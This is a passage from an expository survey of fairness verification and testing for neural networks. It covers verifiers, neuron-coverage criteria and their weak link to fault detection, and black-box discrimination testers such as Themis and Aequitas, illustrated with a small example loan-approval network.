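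A pair of inputs is also a poor measure of how severe the discrimination is. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) counts how many different scores a person can get across the combinations of protected attributes, with everything else about them held fixed. Scores count as different if they are more than about 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's tool, HyFair, gives each ReLU a yes/no variable for on or off and passes two copies of the network to an optimizer, which looks for the largest gap between their outputs. A random search then starts from the pairs the optimizer finds. On one income network, the search found 2,245 violations on average, but only about four of them reached the maximum of 19 different scores. A developer would presumably want to see those four first. With a solver limit of 100 seconds, HyFair found more discriminatory pairs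 than Fairify in 17 of 20 networks.

Newer tools prove different properties. FairNNV, part of the toolkit in *NNV3* (2026), certifies fairness for one person at a time. On income data, it verified fairness for 87% to 89% of the people sampled, in under 0.8 seconds each, when only the protected attribute changed. If that attribute has two values, running the network once with each value would answer the same question. The method is more useful when the other attributes may also vary slightly, but the share of people it can verify falls as the permitted variation grows.

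In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) track the difference between two copies of each neuron. In the example network, changing the group shifts the first neuron by at most 0.4 and the second by at most 0.3. The score therefore drops by at most 0.7, which proves without any splitting that anyone who scores above 0.7 in group 0 would also get the loan in group 1. Their 817 test problems concern aircraft control and image recognition rather than fairness. The method solved more of them than competing methods did, but it can still raise false alarms.

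Another option is to build a network that is easy to certify. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from a provably fair network and uses a training method that provably keeps it fair. The proof covers the whole input domain, which Fairify's proofs never did for networks that other people had already trained. Checking a starting network with Fairify took 38.1 minutes across 16,000 boxes. With ordinary training, between 26% and 97% of the tested inputs were treated fairly, depending on the dataset.

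Group fairness requires a different kind of proof, because an approval rate depends on who applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes verifiers that split the input domain and compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of each outcome for an assumed population, so the proof holds only for that population.

### Proof without understanding

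Because a proof covers every input in the stated range, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, describes the result as a certificate rather than a test-set score. Engineers had tested an earlier aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks whose inputs vary continuously, since a fault could lie between any two simulated cases. In fairness testing, *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* found violations in more of the 25 benchmark networks than Fairify did, but the paper notes that a search that finds no violation does not automatically prove fairness.

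People can prove properties of a network without understanding it. Katz and colleagues argue for automatic verification because large networks are "incomprehensible to humans". Verification requires white-box access to the weights but not interpretability, so nobody needs to know what the weights represent. The derivation for the example network would have been the same if the inputs had been called a, b and c and nobody had connected the first neuron with ability to pay. However, the proof doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does.

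A proof is also only as useful as the property being proved. Katz and colleagues tested the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed in 35 of 36 networks. The counterexamples were genuine, but the property was too strict, and the failures were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advice.

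The verifier may have faults too. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so its answers are not fully guaranteed, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. Akash and colleagues report certifying two bank-marketing networks as fair, but Fairify found violations in both, according to their own results, and FairQuant found thousands in each. Anyone can confirm a discriminatory pair by running the network on both inputs, so if the tools were checking the same property, the certificates must be wrong.

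### Whether explanations save an auditor work

An outside auditor may have no access to the weights and must query the model through its owner. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, asked how many fewer queries the auditor needs if the owner supplies an explanation with each decision. The auditor wants to know whether a given attribute, such as sex, ever changes the outcome. Without explanations, the simplest method is to test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that attribute. If the outcome differs in 1% of all such pairs, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one.

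For a linear model, a single query can be enough to tell whether the model uses an applicant's group. Suppose the owner returns a *counterfactual explanation*, meaning the closest input that would receive a different decision. The shortest way to the boundary changes each attribute in proportion to its weight. In the linear loan model from earlier, the applicant in group 0 with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 would get back an income of about 0.522, a debt of 0.439 and a group of 0.016. No applicant can have a group of 0.016, but because the value changed, the weight on group can't be zero.

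Other explanations help less reliably. An *anchor* is a region around the input in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, revealing an anchor helps no more than revealing the decision alone, but in experiments on income data, typical anchors cut the number of questions by more than half. For a decision tree, the owner can reveal the path that led to the decision. The worst-case number of questions then grows with the number of nodes, but a tree with 1,158 nodes took about 10 questions on average, compared with 160 for random testing.

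These theorems cover linear models and decision trees, not neural networks. A ReLU network is linear only within one on/off pattern, so a counterfactual would reveal the weight on the group for that pattern but not for the others. The results also assume that the model's owner is honest. Yadav and colleagues calculate that if the owner might lie about anchors, checking the anchors can take more queries than ignoring them and testing random pairs.

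Explanations with a guarantee are also hard to compute. A *sufficient reason* is a set of attributes whose values fix the decision whatever the other attributes are. In the example network, an income of 0.2 is a sufficient reason for refusal, because no combination of debt and group can lift the score above −0.1. An applicant is treated fairly exactly when their attributes other than group are a sufficient reason for the decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that checking a proposed sufficient reason is quick for a decision tree or a single neuron, but coNP-complete for a network with several layers, as hard as proving that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is believed to be harder still. Finding the fewest attributes whose change would reverse a decision is also quick for trees but NP-hard for networks,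 according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). If an auditor demands a guaranteed explanation of a network's decision, the owner must therefore solve a verification problem first.

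## Measuring how much of a network has been tested

When a verifier leaves most inputs undecided, as FairQuant did for one income network, the tester has to go back to running test cases and needs a way to judge when they have run enough. Programmers use code coverage as a rough guide. Since 2017, researchers have tried to build an equivalent for neural networks, usually by counting active neurons instead of executed statements. This requires white-box access but not interpretability, because a tool can record that a neuron was active without anyone knowing what it represents.

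### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* defines neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose activation passes a threshold t on at least one test input:

```
neuron coverage = (neurons with activation above t on at least one test) / (all neurons)
```

The tester chooses the threshold t. At t = 0, a neuron counts as covered if any test input turns it on. Higher thresholds are harder to meet. With these, the tool may first rescale each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1.

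In most of the systems that DeepXplore tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Ten random inputs ran all of the code in each of its 15 networks, but neuron coverage, the share of neurons activated, ranged from 0.3% to 33% at an activation threshold of t = 0.75. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 58% to 84% of the neurons, depending on the network. Neuron coverage can therefore still increase after tests have run all of the code, but this alone doesn't make it worth increasing.

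The paper's best evidence that neuron coverage tracks learned rules comes from a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits. Different digits seem to activate partly different neurons, but this result is weak evidence on whether tests that reach more neurons will find more faults.

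### Using networks to check one another

Neuron coverage measures the share of a network's neurons that the tests activated, not whether the outputs were right. To find wrong outputs, DeepXplore compares three networks trained for the same task and treats any disagreement as a sign of error, so nobody has to label the inputs.

The tool searches for inputs that make the networks disagree and also activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. It starts from an ordinary input that all the networks assign to the same class c. It then picks one network and one inactive neuron at random, and tries to maximize a combined objective:

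```
objective =   (the other networks' confidence in c)
            − λ1 · (the chosen network's confidence in c)
            + λ2 · (the chosen neuron's activation)
```

The constants λ1 and λ2 set the weight of each goal. The tool computes the gradient of this objective, moves the input a small step in that direction, and repeats until the networks disagree. Constraints keep the inputs realistic. For example, the tool can make a whole image brighter or darker, or add entries to an Android app's manifest but not remove any.

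The linear loan model from earlier can serve as a second network alongside the example network. For an applicant in group 0 with income 0.5 and debt 0.3, the linear model gives a score of 0.05 and the example network gives 0.2, so both approve. Suppose the search tries to make the example network refuse, with λ1 = 1 and no coverage term, using scores in place of confidences. The objective is then the linear score minus the example network's score, and its gradient is −1 for income and 0.5 for debt. A step of 0.05 times this gradient changes income to 0.45 and debt to 0.325. The example network still approves, with a score of 0.075, but the linear model's score falls to −0.0125, so it now refuses. The search was aiming for the opposite disagreement, but this one is equally useful to the tester.

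Starting from 2,000 ordinary inputs per task, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network, at an average of about one per second on a laptop. In three runs on handwritten digits, including the coverage term raised neuron coverage by only one or two percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by about a tenth. The images were also 7% to 30% further from their starting points. The paper presents this as greater diversity, but distance from the starting image doesn't show how many different faults the tests found.

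The method also misses errors that all the networks share, as Sekhon and Fleming pointed out. For example, the linear model and the example network both approve an applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 in group 0 but refuse the same applicant in group 1. The two models agree on each input, so comparing them does not reveal the discrimination. *DeepXplore* acknowledges this limitation but considers shared mistakes unlikely because developers usually build their networks independently. This argument is weaker for fairness, because networks trained on the same biased records may well learn the same bias.

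### Full coverage with the defect still hidden

Fairness testers can avoid this problem by running each applicant once per group and checking that the decision stays the same. Suppose a tester does this with the example network and uses neuron coverage just to decide when to stop. The first applicant is in group 0 and has income 0.3 and debt 0.5, which gives h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 0.2. Both neurons are active, so coverage at t = 0 is already 100%. The score is −0.6 in group 0 and −1.0 in group 1, so the network refuses the applicant in both groups and the check passes. The tester stops without discovering that the group changes the decision for about 22% of all combinations of income and debt.

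A stricter tester could insist on a test for every on/off pattern of the neurons. The example network has four such patterns, and these four applicants, all in group 0 to begin with, cover them:

| Income | Debt | Active neurons | Decision in group 0 | Decision in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | first | approved | approved |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | both | refused | refused |
| 0 | 0.5 | second | refused | refused |
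| 0 | 0 | neither | refused | refused |

All four pairs pass the fairness check. Applicants with the same on/off pattern can still have scores above or below zero. The discrimination affects only applicants whose scores are close enough to zero that their group can change the decision, and no one in these four pairs has such a score.

### Stricter criteria

Later criteria divide a network's behavior more finely. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) give formal definitions of several in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*.

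*K-multisection coverage* uses the training data to find each neuron's lowest and highest activation, divides this range into k equal sections, and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. If the example network's training data contain every possible applicant, h1 ranges from 0 to 2 and h2 from 0 to 1.3. With k = 10, the two neurons have 20 sections, and the applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.5 reaches only two, so coverage is 10% instead of 100%. Full coverage takes at least ten tests because each applicant reaches one section per neuron. But a tester could reach all 20 sections using only applicants whose decision doesn't depend on their group.

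*Boundary coverage* counts the neurons that the tests push outside the range seen in training. A version called strong neuron activation coverage counts only activations above the highest training value. In the example network, no applicant could push a neuron outside the ranges just given, so boundary coverage would stay at zero regardless of the number of tests. *Top-k coverage* counts a neuron as covered if it is among the k most active in its layer on at least one test. With k = 1, the first two applicants in the table cover both neurons.

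Sun and colleagues adapted *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), a criterion from avionics guidance for the most critical software. Suppose a program acts when "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4" is true. MC/DC requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. For example, if b is not 0 and c is not 4, changing a from 5 to 2 turns the outcome from true to false. Four well-chosen tests can show this for all three conditions.

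The equivalent for networks, *sign-sign coverage*, applies to pairs of neurons in neighboring layers. For each pair, it requires two inputs between which each neuron switches on or off while every other neuron in the earlier layer stays as it was. Three variants replace one or both switches with a large change in value. If the loan decision is treated as the later neuron, the first two applicants in the table satisfy sign-sign coverage for the example network's second neuron, because that neuron switches on, the first neuron stays on, and approval becomes refusal. This criterion would therefore also be partly satisfied without revealing any discrimination.

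Sun and colleagues prove that any set of tests with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage, so their criterion is at least as demanding. They tried it on ten small networks that recognize handwritten digits and covered 87% to 100% of the neuron pairs. Between 6% and 19% of the resulting test pairs were *adversarial examples*, meaning that the network classified two nearly identical images differently. However, they also searched for pairs of images that were as similar as possible, which favors adversarial examples regardless of coverage.

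*Surprise adequacy* instead measures how far a network's activations on a test input are from its activations on the training data. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) states that this distance has no natural maximum. *Surprise coverage* therefore sets lower and upper limits, divides the range between them into buckets, and counts how many buckets the test inputs fall into.

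### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues published a much larger test in 2020, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples. The term evens out the activations within a layer, so that more neurons pass the threshold. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, six that classified images and two that steered cars.

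They then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that the network got wrong. Eight networks, two algorithms and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. These results contradict the assumption that increasing neuron coverage reliably makes a test suite better at finding errors. They do not establish that coverage is generally harmful, because many of the negative correlations were weak, including one of −0.04.

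The choice of threshold can also make the same test suite look nearly complete or barely begun. Before any changes, a suite of 100 images covered an average of 86% of the neurons at t = 0 but only 1.2% at t = 0.75.

Higher coverage also tended to come with less natural-looking images. Of 64 results, 44 showed a negative link between coverage and how natural the images looked, and only one showed a strong positive link. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so increasing coverage also pushed the networks' answers toward those classes. A fairness tester could therefore end up with a suite that contains many approvals and few refusals, or the reverse.

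How the suites were made limits what the correlations can show. The algorithms fooled the networks 65% of the time on average with no weight on the coverage term, but only 35% of the time at the highest weight. An algorithm given a second goal will often do worse at its first. Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that aiming for coverage can interfere with finding errors, but not that a high-coverage suite assembled another way, such as by choosing among real photographs, would find fewer errors. They describe their result as a lack of correlation rather than causation, and say they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

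In response, Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure without a threshold in 2023, called NLC, short for "neural coverage". It measures how much the activations in each layer vary across the tests and how much they vary together, and adds up the results. Kim and colleagues objected that such a measure can fall when a tester adds tests, even though the larger suite tests everything the smaller one did and more. For example, if a neuron's activations on two tests are 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

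Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this and proposed ignoring any test that would lower the value. But then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 10 and −10 come first, the tool ignores the other two and reports 100, but if the tests with 5 and −5 come first, it keeps all four and reports 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for each of six combinations of network and dataset. Order alone made a modest difference, with the lowest value between 0.8% and 10.4% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. The last layer accounted for over 89% of the total, which makes it hard to regard NLC as a measure of the whole network.

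Most of these experiments used networks that process images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven criteria on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that the model now got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. In one of their examples, changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

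The second group of altered texts, the harmless ones, is an important control because almost any new input can raise coverage. A rise after adding errors therefore doesn't show that the criterion responds to errors. The erroneous texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones according to the paper's main finding, or 0.28% according to its detailed results. In models of the same general design as GPT-2 and Llama, for instance, harmless texts raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and erroneous texts by 22.1. The difference was statistically significant for many of the criteria, so it is probably real, but it is too small to help a tester much.

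The same criteria were considerably better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of real texts with two sets made up largely of slightly altered copies of a small sample. In 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion, coverage was highest for the real texts and lowest for the smaller set of copies, as they expected. In 30 of 33, coverage was highest for a set with two classes of text, lower for an equally large set with one class, and lowest for a set half that size. Coverage could therefore help a tester notice that a test suite is repetitive or leaves out a whole category.

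This favorable result depends partly on a disputed assumption. The ranking of real texts above altered copies follows a method from the original NLC study, which assumed that copies of 100 images must be less diverse than 10,000 real ones. Kim and colleagues argue that whether that is true depends on how one measures diversity. Using one measure based on clustering, they found that 40 images could represent a full test set of 10,000. The result for classes of text is more reliable because anyone can count the classes.

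Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage can guide the search for errors. A program repeatedly altered 1,000 texts, for example by replacing words with synonyms, and kept an altered text for further changes if it increased coverage. They counted how many of 10,000 generated texts were adversarial:

| What guided the search | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
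| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain from combining all three criteria as 4.56%, but its introduction gives 3.35%. The counts match the abstract, since 2,045 is 456 more than 1,589, or 4.56 percentage points. That is 29% more adversarial texts, so the abstract's word "slightly" may understate the gain. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 texts, which could easily be chance. Measuring all three criteria took about four and a half minutes for the classification tasks and over two hours for the text-generation tasks.

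### The comparison with code coverage

Defenders of neuron coverage can reply that code coverage doesn't predict faults very well either. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work by Inozemtseva and colleagues that found no consistent correlation between code coverage and how well tests detect faults. Programmers use code coverage anyway, so a weak correlation doesn't justify abandoning the equivalent for networks. Kim and colleagues add that coverage and fault detection are different goals. A single test can trigger a crash while covering little of the program, and a broad set of ordinary tests may cover most of it without finding a fault.

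This is a reasonable argument for treating low coverage as a warning. Tests that never activate the example network's second neuron cannot reveal that its contribution to the score is wrong, just as tests that never run line 4 of the loan program cannot expose its bug. A tester who tried only applicants in group 0 with more income than debt would never activate that neuron, and the resulting neuron coverage of 50% would be a useful hint that the tests had missed something.

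But code coverage also helps a programmer decide what to do next. If line 4 hasn't been executed, the programmer knows to add a test with a high-income applicant. A tester who learns that neuron 3,369 has never been active gets no such guidance. A tool like DeepXplore can search for an input that activates the neuron, but the tester still won't know what kind of case was missing or whether it matters. A correlation between coverage and faults doesn't measure this drawback of opacity.

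The correlations also can't show that opacity is the reason neuron coverage predicts faults poorly. Coverage may instead be a weak predictor for any kind of software, or it may respond mainly to new inputs, as the results for transformers suggest. These studies also mostly define a fault as an adversarial example, and a criterion that is poor at finding those might be better at finding others. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the criteria on a wider range of faults, such as developers' mistakes in a network's code or training settings.

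To isolate the effect of opacity, researchers would have to change how well people understand a network's parts while keeping everything else the same. They could, for example, compare coverage of individual neurons with coverage of parts whose function they already understood. None of these studies does this. The example network does show that the criteria can fail without opacity. Anyone can understand both of its neurons, yet four tests that cover all its on/off patterns still miss the discrimination.

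Even a strong correlation would show only that counting activations helps predict faults, which it could do whether or not anyone knows what the neurons represent. Finding out whether single neurons represent anything people can name takes experiments on the neurons themselves.

### Counting only the neurons related to fairness

Many neurons in a face-recognition network may have nothing to do with sex or race. In *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, which introduced the tool DeepFAIT, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) therefore tried to restrict coverage to the relevant neurons.

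The researchers' first problem was that an image has no input for sex or race that a tester can change. They trained two image generators, one to make faces from group A resemble group B and the other to do the reverse. The training penalizes unnecessary changes and requires that converting a face to the other group and back restores the original. The original and converted faces form an imperfect discriminatory pair, because the generator may also alter things other than the protected attribute.

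DeepFAIT then records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two images in a pair. For each neuron, it uses a statistical test to compare the differences from pairs where the network's answer changed with those from pairs where it stayed the same. If the two sets of differences are unlikely to come from the same distribution, DeepFAIT labels the neuron as fairness-related.

This excluded few neurons. In the five deepest layers of one face-recognition network, 65% to 100% of the neurons in each layer qualified. A statistical test on many images can detect differences too small to matter. Most of the qualifying neurons had only a weak link with fairness and a few had a very strong one, so the strength of the link is more informative than whether a neuron qualified.

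DeepFAIT uses five measures to compare the activations of the two images in a pair. The first is the number of neurons active for both images, divided by the number active for either. The second compares the overall pattern of activations (cosine similarity), and the third compares how the activations rank. The other two measure how much a single neuron's activation differs between the images, in absolute and relative terms. The tool divides the range of each measure into 1,000 bins, and coverage is the share of bins that the test pairs fall into.

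In the example network, the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 produces activations of 0.8 and 0 in group 0, and 0.4 and 0.1 in group 1. One neuron is active in both groups and two are active in at least one, so the first measure is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for the applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.5, who gets the same decision in both groups. The cosine similarity is 0.97 for the first applicant, whose decision changes with the group, and 0.89 for the second, so the discriminatory pair has the more similar activations. Filling the bins guarantees some variety among the test pairs, but not that any of them will reveal discrimination.

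To test whether their measures are related to fairness, Zhang and colleagues made 40 altered versions of one face-recognition network, for example by shuffling its weights. Between 64% and 89% of the image pairs in the test set received the same answer, depending on the version. For each version, they measured the coverage of 10,000 pairs that it treated fairly. The three measures that compare whole layers correlated with fairness at 0.85 or higher, while the two that compare single neurons correlated negatively, at −0.69 and −0.90.

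They explain the positive correlations by saying that a fairer network can tolerate larger internal differences without changing its answer, and the negative ones by saying that it has smaller internal differences. Both explanations could be true of different measures, but together they would fit almost any result. The correlations are also across versions of a network rather than sets of tests, so they don't show that a test suite with higher coverage is better at finding discrimination.

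A second experiment comes closer to answering that question by adding discriminatory pairs to 10,000 fair ones. Coverage increased on all five measures. For race in the same face-recognition network, for example, the first measure rose from 71% to 84%. But adding pairs can never empty a bin, so coverage could only stay the same or rise. Zhang and colleagues did not compare this with adding the same number of new fair pairs, the control that Ren and colleagues later used for transformers. Without that control, there is no way to tell how much of the increase came from the discrimination rather than from having more tests.

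## Fairness tests that use only inputs and outputs

DeepFAIT has to record the activation of every neuron. An outside tester may only be able to submit applications and read the decisions, but that is enough to look for discriminatory pairs. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presented Themis, a tool that needs only a runnable program and a description of its valid inputs. Themis generates a random applicant, runs the program, changes only the protected attribute, and runs the program again. If the decisions differ, it has found a discriminatory pair.

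This is the metamorphic relation for fairness described earlier, with each decision serving as the oracle for the other. It is also a small controlled experiment in which only the applicant's protected attribute changes, so that attribute must have caused any difference between the decisions. Because the experiment uses only inputs and outputs, it works the same way on an opaque neural network as on a handwritten program.

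### Two scores for discrimination

Themis reports two numbers:

```
causal score = (inputs whose decision changes when only the protected attributes change) / (all inputs)
group score  = (highest approval rate of any group) − (lowest approval rate of any group)
```

If incomes and debts in the example network are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the network approves 47.9% of group 0 and 26.25% of group 1, so the group score is 21.7%. The causal score is also 21.7% (exactly 13/60), the combined area of the three regions the verifier found earlier. The two scores are equal because the network never favors group 1.

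The group score and the causal score can differ when discrimination runs in both directions. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a lender that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. Both groups have the same approval rate, so the group score is zero. But if the random choice is unrelated to savings, changing only the color changes the decision for 42% of applicants. Half of these are big savers who would get the loan only as green, and the other half are smaller savers who would get it only as purple. Galhotra and colleagues also prove that the group score over all possible inputs never exceeds the causal score.

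### Sampling and pruning

Themis can't try every input, so it estimates the scores from a random sample and stops when the margin of error is small enough:

margin = z · √(p(1 − p) / r)

Here p is the share of discriminatory inputs so far, r is the number of inputs tried, and z depends on the confidence required (about 2.58 for 99%). For the example network, estimating the causal score to within five percentage points takes about 450 applicants. Finding a first pair takes only about five tries on average (60/13), because each random applicant has a 13/60 chance of revealing one.

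Random sampling is slow when discriminatory inputs are rare. If the group changes the decision for one applicant in 10,000, the tester needs 10,000 tries on average to find the first. Themis can also stop too early. If the first few hundred applicants include no discriminatory pair, p and the calculated margin are both zero, so Themis stops as soon as it passes its minimum sample size and reports a score of zero. As in the auditing example, finding no discrimination among 300 applicants shows only that the true rate is probably below 1%.

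A tester may also not know which attributes to check, and 20 attributes have over a million combinations. Themis reduces the work by *pruning*, which works because adding attributes to a combination can never lower its score. An applicant whose decision changes with race alone still counts when the tester can also change age. So once Themis finds that a program discriminates by race above a chosen threshold, it can skip every larger combination that includes race.

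In a search for all combinations with a score of at least 75%, pruning reduced the number of tests by an average factor of 148 for the causal score and 2,849 for the group score. A few very large reductions dominate these averages. The geometric means, which are less sensitive to extreme values, are 26 and 151, and on some systems pruning removed less than a fifth of the tests. Pruning cuts the most tests on programs that discriminate heavily, so fairer programs take longer to check.

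### What Themis found

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 systems that predict income from census data or creditworthiness from German bank records. Twelve of them came from four methods designed to avoid discrimination by race or gender. These methods were variants of logistic regression, decision trees and naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier), not neural networks. Three of the twelve, all trained on census data, show how mixed the results were:

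| Method | Designed not to discriminate by | Race: group score | Race: causal score | Gender: group score | Gender: causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | gender | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Naive Bayes | race | 0.08% | 0.08% | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Naive Bayes | gender | 2.43% | 2.91% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

(The second row has a group score above its causal score, which the theorem rules out for exact values. Both numbers are estimates from samples.)

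The decision tree approved men and women at nearly equal rates, yet changing only the gender reversed its decision for 11% of inputs. Its designers had aimed for a version of group fairness, which it roughly achieved, but this test measures a different kind of fairness. The naive Bayes model designed to be fair by race discriminated heavily by gender. Except for logistic regression, the ordinary methods usually discriminated less than their fairness-aware counterparts. These results are a reason to test supposedly fair models, but they cover only 20 systems and two datasets, so they don't show that fairness methods generally increase discrimination.

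One ordinary system had a causal score of 98.1% for race and country of origin together. This need not mean near-total discrimination, because an input counts if any change to the two attributes reverses its decision, and there are many countries to try. Like the verifiers' percentages, the score also weights every possible input equally. Themis can instead compute the same scores on a realistic population, which the paper calls *apparent discrimination*. If every applicant to the example network had an income of at least 0.8 and a debt of at most 0.5, the apparent score would be zero, because the network approves everybody in that range.

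### Proxies, and people who could not exist

In 2016 Amazon used software to decide which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. According to Galhotra and colleagues, it left out minority neighborhoods, often when every surrounding neighborhood was included. The software used characteristics correlated with race rather than race itself, so a tester would have had no race input to change.

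The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose the lender replaces g in the example network with a postcode of 0 or 1 and keeps the weights. Nine in ten people in group 0 live in postcode 0, nine in ten in group 1 live in postcode 1, and both groups have the same spread of incomes and debts. The causal score for group is now zero because the network never receives the group. But the network approves 45.8% of group 0 and 28.4% of group 1.

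Adding the group back as an unused input wouldn't expose this gap. Themis draws each input at random, which breaks the link between group and postcode, so its group score would also be about zero. To expose it, the tester has to run the network on real applicants and know which group each belongs to. Changing the postcode alone would show that it affects 21.7% of applicants, but somebody would then have to decide whether a lender may use postcodes. Comparing two decisions therefore tests only whether the model uses the protected attribute directly.

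Changing one attribute can also produce a record of a person who could not exist. Census records include family relationships, so changing only a married man's sex produces a female "husband". A network may give an odd output for such a record without that output ever affecting an applicant. The tester could change the related attributes too, but the comparison would then no longer isolate the effect of sex. Galhotra and colleagues say that one tool that does this can mask some discrimination, although the discrimination it does find is more likely to occur in practice.

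### Searching near pairs already found

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents Aequitas, a tool designed to speed up the search for discriminatory inputs when they are rare. Aequitas assumes that a model usually treats similar inputs alike, so an applicant who resembles a member of one discriminatory pair will often belong to another such pair.

The tool first samples at random, as Themis does, and keeps the discriminatory inputs it finds. It then moves one unprotected attribute of each input up or down by one step and checks the new input by changing the protected attribute. Suppose a step is 0.05 and the tool has found the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 in the example network. All four possible moves (income up or down, debt up or down) lead to another discriminatory input, whereas a random sample would be discriminatory only about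 one time in five. A second step up in income, to 0.7, leaves the discriminatory region because the network then approves the applicant in both groups.

The simplest version of Aequitas changes inputs at random. A "semi-directed" version learns which direction of change tends to produce discriminatory inputs for each attribute, and a "fully directed" version also learns which attributes to change. A black-box tool has to learn promising directions from the results of earlier tests because it can't calculate them from gradients.

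Udeshi and colleagues compared the fully directed version with random testing on six classifiers that predict whether a person earns over $50,000. They trained these on about 32,000 census records and tested only for gender discrimination:

| Classifier | Discriminatory share, random tests | Discriminatory share, Aequitas |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.45% | 70.32% |
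| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.18% | 1.22% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.90% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 6.65% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 8.34% | 34.98% |
| Random forest and decision tree combined | 8.23% | 37.90% |

A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest gap it can. Aequitas raised the share of discriminatory inputs by a factor of 9.6 on average, and by 8.4 for the neural network. Producing 10,000 such inputs for the network took 208 seconds instead of 6,157. The classifier designed to be fair again did worse than its ordinary counterpart.

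The 70% is a share of the tests that Aequitas chose to run, so it is a poor measure of how often the model discriminates. To estimate that rate, the tool returns to random sampling, which gave 3.86%. A large number of discriminatory inputs also doesn't mean a large number of separate faults. The lender would learn little more from ten thousand variations on the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 than from the first one.

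Aequitas also can't begin its search until random sampling finds a discriminatory input. A thousand random tries will almost certainly include one if 1% of inputs are discriminatory, but the chance is below 10% if only one in 10,000 is. Aequitas therefore does little to help find the first discriminatory input when such inputs are very rare.

Finding many similar pairs can still help repair a model. Udeshi and colleagues added some of the discriminatory inputs to the training data and retrained each model, stopping when the estimated share of discriminatory inputs no longer fell. That share fell by 43% on average. The decision tree improved most, from 0.48% to 0.027%, while the neural network went from 0.39% to 0.28%. But a training example needs a correct answer, so the oracle problem returns. They suggest a majority vote among several classifiers, which could repeat a bias the classifiers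 share.

### Using a readable tree to choose the tests

For ordinary programs, *symbolic execution* is a more systematic way to find new cases. In the loan program from earlier, an applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.2 follows a path where income is below 0.8 and income minus debt is above 0.3. A tool can reverse the first condition and use a constraint solver to find an input with an income of at least 0.8. The solver might return an income of 0.9, which runs the untested line 4.

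A neural network has no such readable conditions. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, therefore took them from a *surrogate model*, a simpler model fitted to imitate the one under test. Their method, which later papers call Symbolic Generation, works like this:

1. Take a person from the training data and check whether changing the protected attributes changes the decision.
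2. Make many small variations on this person and ask the model to decide each one.
3. Fit a decision tree to the answers, and read off the conditions that lead to this person's decision.
4. Reverse one condition that doesn't involve a protected attribute, and have a solver find a matching input.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new input.

Each condition has a confidence value. If the person belongs to a discriminatory pair, the tool reverses low-confidence conditions and keeps the rest, which the paper calls directed search. The reversed conditions seem to matter little, so the new input will probably be discriminatory too. In undirected search, the tool reverses high-confidence conditions to reach parts of the input space where the model behaves differently.

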